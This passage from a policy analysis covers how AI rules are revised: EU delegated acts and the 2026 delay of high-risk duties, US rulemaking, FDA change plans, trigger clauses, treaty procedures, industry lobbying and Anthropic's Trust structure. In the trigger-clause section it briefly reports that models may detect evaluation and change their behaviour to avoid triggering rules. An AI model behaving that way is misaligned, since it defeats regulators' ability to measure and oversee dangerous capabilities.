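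Signatories choose the safeguards they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art" and justify their choice, so the code can stay current for some time without being rewritten. However, Gardhouse and colleagues point out that companies may interpret the same commitment differently, which makes it harder to enforce.

### The argument over "future-proof" law

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) rejects lawmakers' common hope that broad wording will spare them these updates. The first draft of the AI Act classified systems by their purpose, and even a generous reading of those categories could not have covered ChatGPT, which can write a poem or suggest a diagnosis. Schrepel argues that lawmakers could fix this fairly easily only because they had not yet passed the Act.

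*Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026, *European Journal of Risk Regulation*) compared eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 on 14 criteria, such as whether regulators must collect data and who may start a revision. Nearly all of the laws set dates for review, usually every three to five years. Only the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, gives regulators something close to real-time data. Under all eight, only the Commission can formally start a revision. The AI Act did better than most because it created expert bodies that can recommend changes, but delegated acts cannot alter its core definitions.

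The comparison covers what the laws allow. It doesn't test whether laws with more of these features kept up better, and most of the laws are too recent for such a test. In the 2025 essay, Schrepel wrongly states that the Commission can add high-risk uses to the list but not remove them. Under Articles 7(3) and 97, the Commission can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that overall protection does not fall.

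Schrepel's main remedy is to let more people start a review. For example, member states with at least 35% of the EU's population could demand one, or a review could follow automatically once incidents passed a set number. Officials would then have to propose a change or explain why they wanted none. Critics worry that constant revision would make planning hard for companies, especially small ones. Schrepel answers that companies can plan if they know beforehand what prompts a review and how it proceeds, and that obsolete rules do harm too. Schrepel concedes that monitoring will not reveal companies that a rule discouraged from starting.

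*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) also recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, but it treats extreme risks separately and recommends planning for specific scenarios before they occur. Such planning matters for AI because a regulator that revises its rules in response to incidents may not learn about a catastrophic risk until the harm has happened.

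### American agencies and the limits on delegation

American agencies can also rewrite rules without a new statute. The agency publishes a proposal, invites public comment, answers the significant comments and issues a final rule with its reasons. Companies can then challenge the rule in court. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 government study of 16 rules, which took about four years on average and ranged from one year to nearly 14. The sample is small and old, but four years is longer than the EU took to pass the whole AI Act. If a rule fits the facts for one year and then takes four more to replace, it is out of date 80% of the time.

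Cohen and colleagues attribute much of the delay to resistance by regulated companies, which use their comments to prepare lawsuits. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer an objection properly. An agency that fears this result will spend months answering every comment. Cohen and colleagues want Congress to allow a faster procedure in which agencies revise rules in small steps. They also want it to allow "policy sandboxes", which are experimental regimes whose settings a regulator can adjust as it learns.

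The Constitution only loosely limits how much rulemaking power Congress can give to agencies. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has struck down statutes for failing this test only in 1935, and in 2025 it rejected a challenge to the telephone subsidy fund by six votes to three. A law that told an agency to set testing thresholds for models that could help cause mass casualties would probably meet the requirement.

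Agencies face a greater obstacle when they apply an old statute to a new technology. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of great economic and political importance. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, though it accepted that Congress may expressly let an agency define a term. Congress should therefore state that the agency may raise or lower the threshold and redefine which models the law covers, because a court might not infer either power from a general duty to protect the public.

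Congress also cannot copy the EU's procedure for objections, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single chamber may not veto an agency's decision. Congress can cancel a recent rule by a simple majority in both chambers, but only if the president signs the measure or Congress overrides a veto. The agency then may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law permits it. A hostile majority that cancelled one update to an AI testing rule could therefore keep the outdated version in force for years.

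### Approving changes in advance

Medical software raised the same problem for the FDA, because a manufacturer may want to retrain a diagnostic program every few months. Ordinarily, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new application. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, but any other significant change still needs a new application.

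Suppose a program detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the program still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test images. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make these updates as often as it likes without another FDA decision.

The method suits products with a narrow purpose and a stable test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices by early 2025, 76% of them in radiology and none based on generative AI. A frontier model has no fixed list of uses, and retraining may give it abilities that nobody planned to test. A plan for such a model could cover security fixes and small updates, but would have to exclude any change that raised the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities above an agreed limit.

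### Laws that update themselves

A legislature can also write the update into the law. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) describes laws that adjust to outside data by a rule fixed in advance, without a further vote. For example, under a 1981 law, American income tax brackets rise with inflation, so that inflation alone doesn't push people into higher brackets. Unemployment insurance pays extra benefits when a state's unemployment rate reaches a set level.

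Kysar likes the method because it keeps control with Congress and a new president cannot simply reverse the policy. A company can also plan around a published formula. But legislators must know in advance which facts will matter and how the law should respond to them. Kysar therefore recommends the method where Congress has good information about the future, and temporary laws where it has little. By that test, most AI regulation is a poor candidate for the method. A formula might work for a compute threshold, but legislators would still have to choose whether the threshold should track a fixed capability or the leading models.

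A formula also lasts only as long as Congress accepts its results. One formula linked what Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid doctors to economic growth and other factors. Congress overrode it more often than not and repealed it in 2015. A formula also depends on the agency that supplies its data. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which calculates inflation and unemployment, after a weak jobs report. A president who could dismiss the people who measure AI capabilities could influence an automatic rule without changing its text.

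Trigger clauses work on the same principle, but bring a whole rule into effect when a stated condition is met. In 2005 South Dakota passed an abortion ban that would apply if the Supreme Court ever allowed it. The Court did so in June 2022, and the ban took effect at once, without a new vote. Jefferson would have objected, but the ban's supporters could reply that the legislature had had 17 years to repeal it.

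A law might require much stricter security for any AI model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. Companies might accept this requirement more readily while it is hypothetical, and nobody would have to persuade a legislature during a crisis. But if the statute named a particular test, that test could soon become useless, as the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests did within months. If the statute described only the ability, an official would have to decide whether a model had it, and companies would lobby that official. Rost adds that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, so a dangerous model might never trigger the requirement. The Delaney Clause had the opposite problem, because better laboratory instruments triggered it more and more often.

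### Updating a treaty

Treaties are usually harder to change than statutes, because each country decides for itself whether to accept an amendment. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, partly avoids this problem. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only countries that ratify it, but members can speed up cuts to a listed chemical through an "adjustment", which binds all of them six months after formal notice. Members try to agree on adjustments by consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others.

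The 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out, first by 2000 and then by 1996. Expert panels updated the scientific and technical assessments at least every four years. Industry helped too, because DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the substitutes. AI developers have no comparable product to sell in place of a model they must withhold.

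Governments update technical rules on shipping safety through tacit acceptance. They struggled to bring changes to the 1960 convention on safety at sea into force because two-thirds of the members had to actively accept each one. Under the 1974 version, once members adopt a change to the technical rules, it takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of members object, or members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, which applied from July 2004.

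Tacit acceptance speeds up a rule change only after governments adopt it. In October 2025, governments were due to adopt a charge on ships' carbon emissions through a similar procedure. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The blocking rule also needs care, because weighting objections can concentrate power in a few countries. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which register ships for owners elsewhere, together account for more than 40% of world tonnage. If an AI treaty weighted objections by computing power, the United States could probably block any change alone.

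American courts might not enforce changes that treaty members agree to after ratification. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions the Montreal Protocol's members made after ratification were not binding law in the United States, partly because treating them as law would raise doubts about delegating power to an international body. An AI treaty with automatic updates would therefore need an American statute telling an agency to apply them.

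### Which methods can industry steer?

| Method | Time for a change | Who can block it | Industry's easiest way to influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Usually three to six months after adoption | Parliament or the Council | Lobby the Commission before it adopts the change |
| Code of practice | Nine months for the first code | No single company, but any can refuse to sign | Help write it |
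| US agency rule | About four years on average | Courts, or Congress with the president | Delay it and sue |
| Pre-approved change plan | As soon as the tests pass | The FDA, when it reviews the plan | Propose the tests and pass marks |
| Formula or trigger clause | Automatic | The legislature, by a new law | Dispute the measurement |
| Treaty adjustment or tacit acceptance | Six months to about two years after adoption | Groups of governments | Lobby governments before the vote |

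Codes of practice and technical standards are probably the rules industry can steer most easily, because it helps to write them and few outsiders can follow the detail. Gardhouse and colleagues report concerns that several American developers had privileged access late in the drafting of the EU code. Oueslati, one of the paper's three authors, had co-written an article raising that concern, so the paper does not confirm it independently. Excluding developers would not solve the problem, since they know the most about their models.

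Companies can also benefit when standards arrive late. The EU cited delays in writing standards for high-risk systems as one reason for changing the AI Act in 2026. Even if nobody caused the delays deliberately, making companies' duties wait for the standards is a weakness, because it gives the companies on the drafting committee little reason to hurry.

American rule-making gives companies more power to stop a change than to write one. Cohen and colleagues note that officials tend to give business comments disproportionate attention, and that these comments more often urge caution than new regulation. A company that prefers the old rule may only need to prolong the debate. Under the EU's delegated acts or tacit acceptance in shipping, opponents must organise enough objections before a deadline to stop a change.

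The same speed helps a regulator that wants to weaken a rule. A Commission under pressure from industry could raise the compute threshold above almost every model within months, unless Parliament or the Council objected. Lawmakers could guard against this by making rules easier to tighten than to loosen. The AI Act does this for high-risk uses, which the Commission can remove from the list only if overall protection does not fall. Similarly, lawmakers could allow the Commission to raise the compute threshold only if published test results show that the newly exempt models are safe. But if that condition were impossible to meet, the threshold would become as rigid as the Delaney Clause.

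## When AI rules were changed, was it learning or pressure?

Outsiders may struggle to tell whether officials who loosen a rule have learned something or given way to pressure. Since 2023 governments have revoked, narrowed, postponed or dropped many of their first AI rules. These rules range from a presidential order that one person could cancel to an EU regulation that the Commission, Parliament and Council had to change together.

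| Instrument or body | What a change required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI safety, October 2023 | The president's signature | Revoked January 2025, reporting rule never finished |
| US rules on federal agencies' own use of AI, 2024 | A new White House memorandum | Replaced April 2025 with fewer rights for the public |
| US AI Safety Institute | A decision by the commerce secretary | Became a standards centre in June 2025 and kept testing models |
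| UK AI Safety Institute | A decision by a minister | Renamed February 2025 with a narrower mandate, testing grew |
| High-risk duties in the EU's AI Act | A Commission proposal and votes in Parliament and Council | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 | A vote in both chambers and the governor's signature | Delayed, then replaced in May 2026 before it took effect |
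| Canada's AI bill, 2022 | Nothing, since it was not yet law | Lapsed January 2025 |
| State AI laws in general | An Act of Congress to block them | Congress has not passed one |

### What one official could change

The US executive order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, covering how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The Republican platform had promised that summer to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office.

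Supporters of the revocation could argue that voters had heard Trump's promise to revoke the order, and that Congress never meant a law about wartime supply to cover AI safety tests. But the administration published no evidence that the reports had slowed anyone down. Three days after the revocation, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under the old order, which was too late to inform the decision.

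The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without a statute. In October 2024 about sixty companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Google, asked Congress to make it permanent, but Congress did not act. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Its new tasks included resisting foreign rules that burden American companies. The center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and continued to test models for risks such as cyberattacks. That autumn it published a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

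The UK institute changed in a similar way. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study the criminal use of AI. Civil society groups objected that biased systems harm people too. The government published no evaluation of the work it was dropping, but the institute's testing of dangerous capabilities expanded.

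Neither institute had legal protection, yet both kept the work that governments and leading companies found useful. Levinson and Sachs would recognise this as a kind of functional entrenchment, though it protected only tasks with powerful users.

### What legislatures changed

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 in a bill that also rewrote privacy law. The act would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left most of the definition to later regulations. Critics said the government had consulted too little before introducing it, and disputes over the privacy sections slowed the whole bill in committee. In January 2025, Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the parliamentary session ended, which killed every unfinished bill. The act had never lost a vote, although Conservative MPs had voted against it in April 2023. The next government's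 AI minister said in June 2025 that Canada would put less weight on regulation.

Two attempts in Congress to block state AI laws have failed. The Senate removed the House's ten-year moratorium, and a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in late 2025. Supporters of these attempts argue that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how American states govern AI, cites a rise in state AI laws from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. That rise is weak evidence of the burden on companies, since many of these laws deal with narrow subjects such as fake election videos.

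Trump's executive order of December 2025 then directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's by name. The president cannot cancel a state statute, but a lawsuit can make a state less willing to defend one. In this case, opponents of state laws who had lost in Congress turned to the executive branch, as the theory of substitution predicts.

These cases fit the expectation that statutes are harder to undo than executive orders. A president ended the federal reporting scheme in a day, while the EU and Colorado needed months of negotiation and kept some of their rules. But nearly all the weakened rules had not yet taken effect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in force, while the high-risk duties due to start a year later were postponed.

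A rule that has not taken effect has few defenders. No company has yet paid to comply, which would give it a reason to want its rivals held to the same standard, and no citizen has used the rights the rule grants. The pattern could also arise because legislators give their most demanding rules the longest lead times. Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations, but a long delay clearly gives opponents more time to fight a rule.

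### Five tests

Weakening a rule can be the right response to new facts, so whether a rule was weakened or strengthened does not show why it changed. Five questions help to distinguish learning from capture.

- Did the government publish new evidence before it decided?
- Does the change match what that evidence showed, in subject and in size?
- Who gained, and who lost?
- Can a later government reverse both the change and its effects?
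- Did critics get a hearing that altered the text?

A supporting study is an unreliable sign of learning, because a captured government can commission a favorable one and an honest government may have to act before one is ready. The question of who gained is especially easy to misuse, because removing a bad rule also benefits the companies it regulated. Campaigners often cite the fact that industry asked for a change, but this is weak evidence of pressure because industry asks for most changes that would save it money.

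A company's request for a looser rule proves little about whether the government gave in to pressure, as an invented example shows. Suppose that companies request 80% of the loosenings a government would make for good reasons, and all of those it makes under pressure. An observer who starts out thinking both explanations equally likely should raise the probability of pressure from 50% to only 56% after learning that companies asked for the change. Suppose also that governments fail to publish evidence for 20% of the changes they make for good reasons and 70% of those they make under pressure. Learning only that the evidence was not published would raise the probability from 50% to 78%.

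### The EU delay

The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed that they apply once technical standards were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament approved the amended text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The final law set fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

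The EU took more than three years to pass the Act and eight months to postpone part of it through the same legislative procedure. The approaching deadline helps explain the speed, because legislators who opposed the delay had to weigh it against duties that would start in August without the standards meant to explain them.

Solid facts support the supporters' account. The standards were late, and many member states had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The European Union concluded that starting on time would raise costs by more than it could justify. *AI omnibus* (2026), a paper from DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association whose members include the largest technology companies, argued that removing the time pressure would let legislators judge properly whether the Act worked. A Commission official insisted that "simplification is not deregulation" (Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay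 high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025)). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the law's adoption, emphasises legal certainty and the new ban on sexual deepfakes.

Liberties, a civil rights group, attributes the delay to intense lobbying by technology companies and governments, including those of the United States, Denmark and Germany. The EU's data protection authorities acknowledged practical problems but warned that postponement could weaken the protection of fundamental rights, as eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* reports.

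The EU partly passes the test on evidence. Anyone could check that the standards were missing, and the Commission published a staff paper and the results of its consultations. But it did no impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no real policy options to compare. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament research service briefing, calls the consultations quite brief. The main call for evidence drew 513 responses, and the Commission published its proposal five weeks after the call closed.

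The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that the staff paper counted savings and ignored costs. For example, the Commission could have estimated the harm that high-risk systems might do during the delay. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, had already investigated why the Commission skipped impact assessments for earlier packages. The Ombudsman made a preliminary finding of maladministration for one of these packages, which covered sustainability rules.

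The evidence also supports only some of the changes. Late standards justify a later start, but they don't explain why the Commission also wanted to drop companies' duty to train their staff in using AI. By the Commission's estimates, which Niestadt summarises, dropping that duty accounted for about €223 million of the €430 million that companies might save each year. The delay accounted for between €68 million and €204 million.

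The Commission also proposed to end a safeguard against companies that wrongly exempt themselves. A company may decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in a high-risk area, but it must then register the system in a public database. Ending this requirement would have saved about €100 per company, or €148,500 a year across the EU. Such a small saving is hard to reconcile with the claim that the burden on companies was the problem.

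The delay gave companies more time to comply, but it left people whom these systems assess for jobs or benefits without protection for another sixteen months. It also disadvantaged companies that had paid to prepare for the August 2026 deadline while their competitors waited.

A later legislature could bring the date forward again, but some effects of the delay would remain. A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin may keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Many of these exemptions may be short because software changes often, and the original Act also set a deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. Still, the postponement extended the exemption to another sixteen months of products.

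Parliament and the Council did listen to critics once the proposal reached them. The table compares what industry groups asked for with what they got.

| Industry request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start high-risk duties at least 12 months after standards appear | Six months for stand-alone systems, by December 2027 at the latest | Fixed date of 2 December 2027 |
| End registration for systems that companies judge not to be high-risk | Yes | No, but a simpler form |
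| Allow sensitive personal data for correcting bias in all AI systems | Yes | Only where "strictly necessary" |
| Give existing generators of images and text 12 months to mark their output | Six months | Four months |
| Regulate AI in products through product law | Not proposed | Yes for machinery |

Legislators also kept a softer version of the training duty and gave the Commission's AI Office more to supervise. But critics failed to stop the delay, which was what industry wanted most. The EU had a real reason to postpone, because it had learned that its own preparations were behind schedule. However, it published nothing to show that the duties themselves were mistaken. Industry pressure is the more convincing explanation for the parts of the proposal that went beyond the evidence. Legislators removed or softened several of those parts through the ordinary legislative procedure.

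### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. It required developers and users to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and users to assess their systems every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" and asked legislators to revisit it before its planned start in February 2026, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in spring 2025, and in a special session that summer they only postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

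In spring 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to have Colorado's AI law declared unconstitutional. On 24 April the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, which LawFuel describes as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law. Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement by granting a joint motion. The judge did not decide whether the law was valid, although some law firms describe the order as the court blocking the law. The attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the law in the meantime, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

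Legislators introduced a replacement for Colorado's AI Act on 1 May and passed it by 57 votes to 6 in one chamber and 34 to 1 in the other. The governor signed it on 14 May. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). People must still be told when AI materially influences an important decision about them.

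The law's supporters describe it as a compromise. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the original act, said the aim had never been to hurt AI (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). He had also invited more groups into the talks. The new text follows recommendations from a working group that Polis had convened the previous autumn, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The lawsuit therefore did not start the rewriting. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the change to wider concern about overregulation, including federal pressure and the EU's agreement in May 2026 to delay its own rules. That agreement came months after the working group began, so at most it reinforced a change already under way.

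The privacy group EPIC describes the change less favourably in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), saying that the new law repeals significant parts of the old one and delays it again. Critics can add that the old act never came into operation, so nobody could have learned from experience whether it prevented discrimination or cost too much. A state task force had reported in February 2025, but it mainly sorted possible amendments by how far companies and consumer groups agreed on them, so its report is evidence of their positions rather than of the act's effects.

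The large majorities are also weaker evidence of agreement than they look. A legislator who voted against the new bill would have been defending a law that the state had stopped enforcing. Many who preferred the old act would therefore have voted for its replacement. In Oh's model, sceptics likewise renew a temporary law if they dislike the alternative more.

Companies gained most from Colorado's change, though opponents had a say in the negotiations. The change is easier to reverse than the EU's delay, because a later legislature can restore the old duties by simple majority and the new law covers every important decision made from 1 January 2027, including those by older systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could still postpone that date. Colorado's change looks like a bargain made under legal threat,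 with much less published evidence than the EU had.

### How AI companies influence policy

Evidence that companies lobbied is easier to find than direct evidence that they influenced the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) reports that the digital industry's yearly spending on lobbying the EU rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. The two campaign groups also compared the Commission's proposals with industry position papers and found close matches on registration, sensitive data and delay. They count 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of the current European Parliament, compared with one in the previous term.

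Their comparison stops at the Commission's proposal, so it leaves out the requests that legislators later refused. It also includes little about who else wanted the same things. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, supported tying the deadlines to the standards, as did small business associations.

Stronger evidence comes from documents about a single decision. In 2023 *Time* published papers showing that OpenAI had lobbied the Commission in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. The final Act does not treat them that way. Even so, the company may have had a good argument, because general-purpose models also have low-risk uses, such as writing birthday cards.

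Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials think about, and 13 mentioned ordinary advocacy. Ten described influence over academic research, and nine described companies' control of information. These are the impressions of a small group, and they can't show how often the influence succeeded. But they suggest that counting meetings misses much of the influence, since an official who depends on developers for the facts may adopt their view without anyone asking for a favour.

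In the United States, OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 648 organisations lobbying on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. The industry also spends on elections. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others committed more than $100 million to a group that opposes strict state rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. AI companies do not all want the same rules, so it is risky to infer capture just because "industry" liked a decision.

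Money may also matter less than which side is defending the status quo. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) followed 98 policy disputes in Washington and found little connection between each side's resources and the result, mostly because attempts to change policy usually fail. Delaying a law that has not taken effect changes the statute but lets companies keep doing what they already do, so lobbyists for a delay are defending existing practice, and that side tends to win.

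### When the next government inherits the system

Governments also write rules for their own use of AI, and those change with elections. Gaikwad and colleagues trace these changes in the United States. Since December 2020, federal agencies have had to keep inventories of the AI they use. A 2024 memorandum also required them to notify people, let them opt out, provide human review and hear appeals. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals, but removed notice and the right to opt out. People who never learn that AI was involved will find it hard to appeal.

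The inventories were better protected than the notices. Trump's first administration introduced them, and Congress wrote them into a statute in 2022, so they had support from both parties and a legal basis that a memorandum could not remove. But agencies can still fail to carry out statutory duties. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that could confirm implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements.

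Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that automation may make an inherited agency easier to misuse. The paper presents a formal model with no data. In the model, a government sets safeguards, then adopts AI to process official decisions, and finally hands the system to a successor, who is an autocrat with probability δ. Some actions are clearly lawful, some clearly unlawful, and many disputed. An automated review must sort all of them into "pass" or "flag", and it must do so consistently to be defensible.

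Consistency helps courts and auditors, but it also lets an insider find out exactly what will be allowed. Peterson gives the example of a leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents. With human staff, the leader has to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively, and some will refuse or talk to the press. With an AI system, loyal officials can revise a disputed decision until it passes, then use the same approach in thousands of cases.

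Once the most blatant abuses have become too risky, reforms that make the system both easier to audit and more standardised can increase the danger. In the model, a temporary push to automate can also have lasting effects, because later democratic governments inherit procedures that are hard to undo.

The result depends on insiders being able to test the boundary repeatedly without anyone stopping them. An AI regulator that automated its reviews of developers' safety reports could make such testing harder to hide by recording every rejected draft and sending the record to a body outside the minister's control. If an official submitted the same decision forty times before it passed, that body would have a record of the thirty-nine rejections.

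## Can AI companies bind their own overseers?

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have set up bodies to oversee themselves and published policies on when they will hold a model back. These are forms of precommitment, but a company may keep the power to undo them. Its oversight body can be read as a small constitution. How firmly these commitments bind the company depends on who chooses the overseers, who can change the rules, by what majority, and after how much notice.

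### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. In 2023 it also gave a trust the power to elect some of its directors through a special class of stock, Class T. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and with no financial interest in the company. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Trust elected one of five directors at first, and was due to elect two from July 2024 and three from November 2024.

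In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the Trust's lawyers explained how it could be changed. The trustees could agree to a change, or a large enough majority of stockholders could impose one without them. The required majority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. According to Longterm Wiki, the November 2025 charter required 75% of the founders' voting stock for one route and 85% of all voting power for the other. Raising the required majority over time is a sensible way to entrench an untested body, because its founders can correct early mistakes while the stakes are still low. The LessWrong post raised the concern that investors might assemble the majority and override the Trust just when it mattered.

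### What the stock market listing changed

Before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, common shareholders elected two directors, investors with preferred shares elected one, and the Trust elected four, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for the listing, describes a single new Class F share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that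 Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but that their shares have no general vote.

All the investors together now have less than half of the vote, which largely removes the danger that critics saw in 2024. The founders gained the power that investors lost. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes how employees can decide a dispute over a board seat. One of the Trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the Trust wants to fill that seat, or to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires all its members to be independent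 directors, but it exempts companies controlled by one holder, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic such a company. The Trust's control of the board therefore allows a founder to sit on a committee that can check the Trust.

The Trust's directors can outvote the others only if it chooses four of the board's seven. It can be sure of choosing three, but the fourth depends on the employees whenever the committee objects. Many employees own shares, so they may not be neutral in a dispute between safety and growth.

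The Trust has also been slow to use its power. It had the right to choose a majority of the board from November 2024, but the directors it chose did not make up a majority until April 2026. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors on each side, and loops notes that under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive normally breaks a tie. In the two years to October 2026, the Trust's directors could outvote the others for about a month.

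According to Zinner, the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. This keeps investors out of the selection, but a trustee who falls out with the others can lose the seat within a year. Only one of the first five trustees, the chair Neil Shah, is still there. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, left in 2024. The other current trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, the security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat is vacant. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

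*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the Trust can block important decisions, but that its main power is choosing directors. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, says he had seen no explicit rule requiring that the release of a dangerous model go to the board.

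Class T has no expiry date, but the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days, so five would have to leave. The Trust would then become the strongest group in the company, and the directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any takeover of the board.

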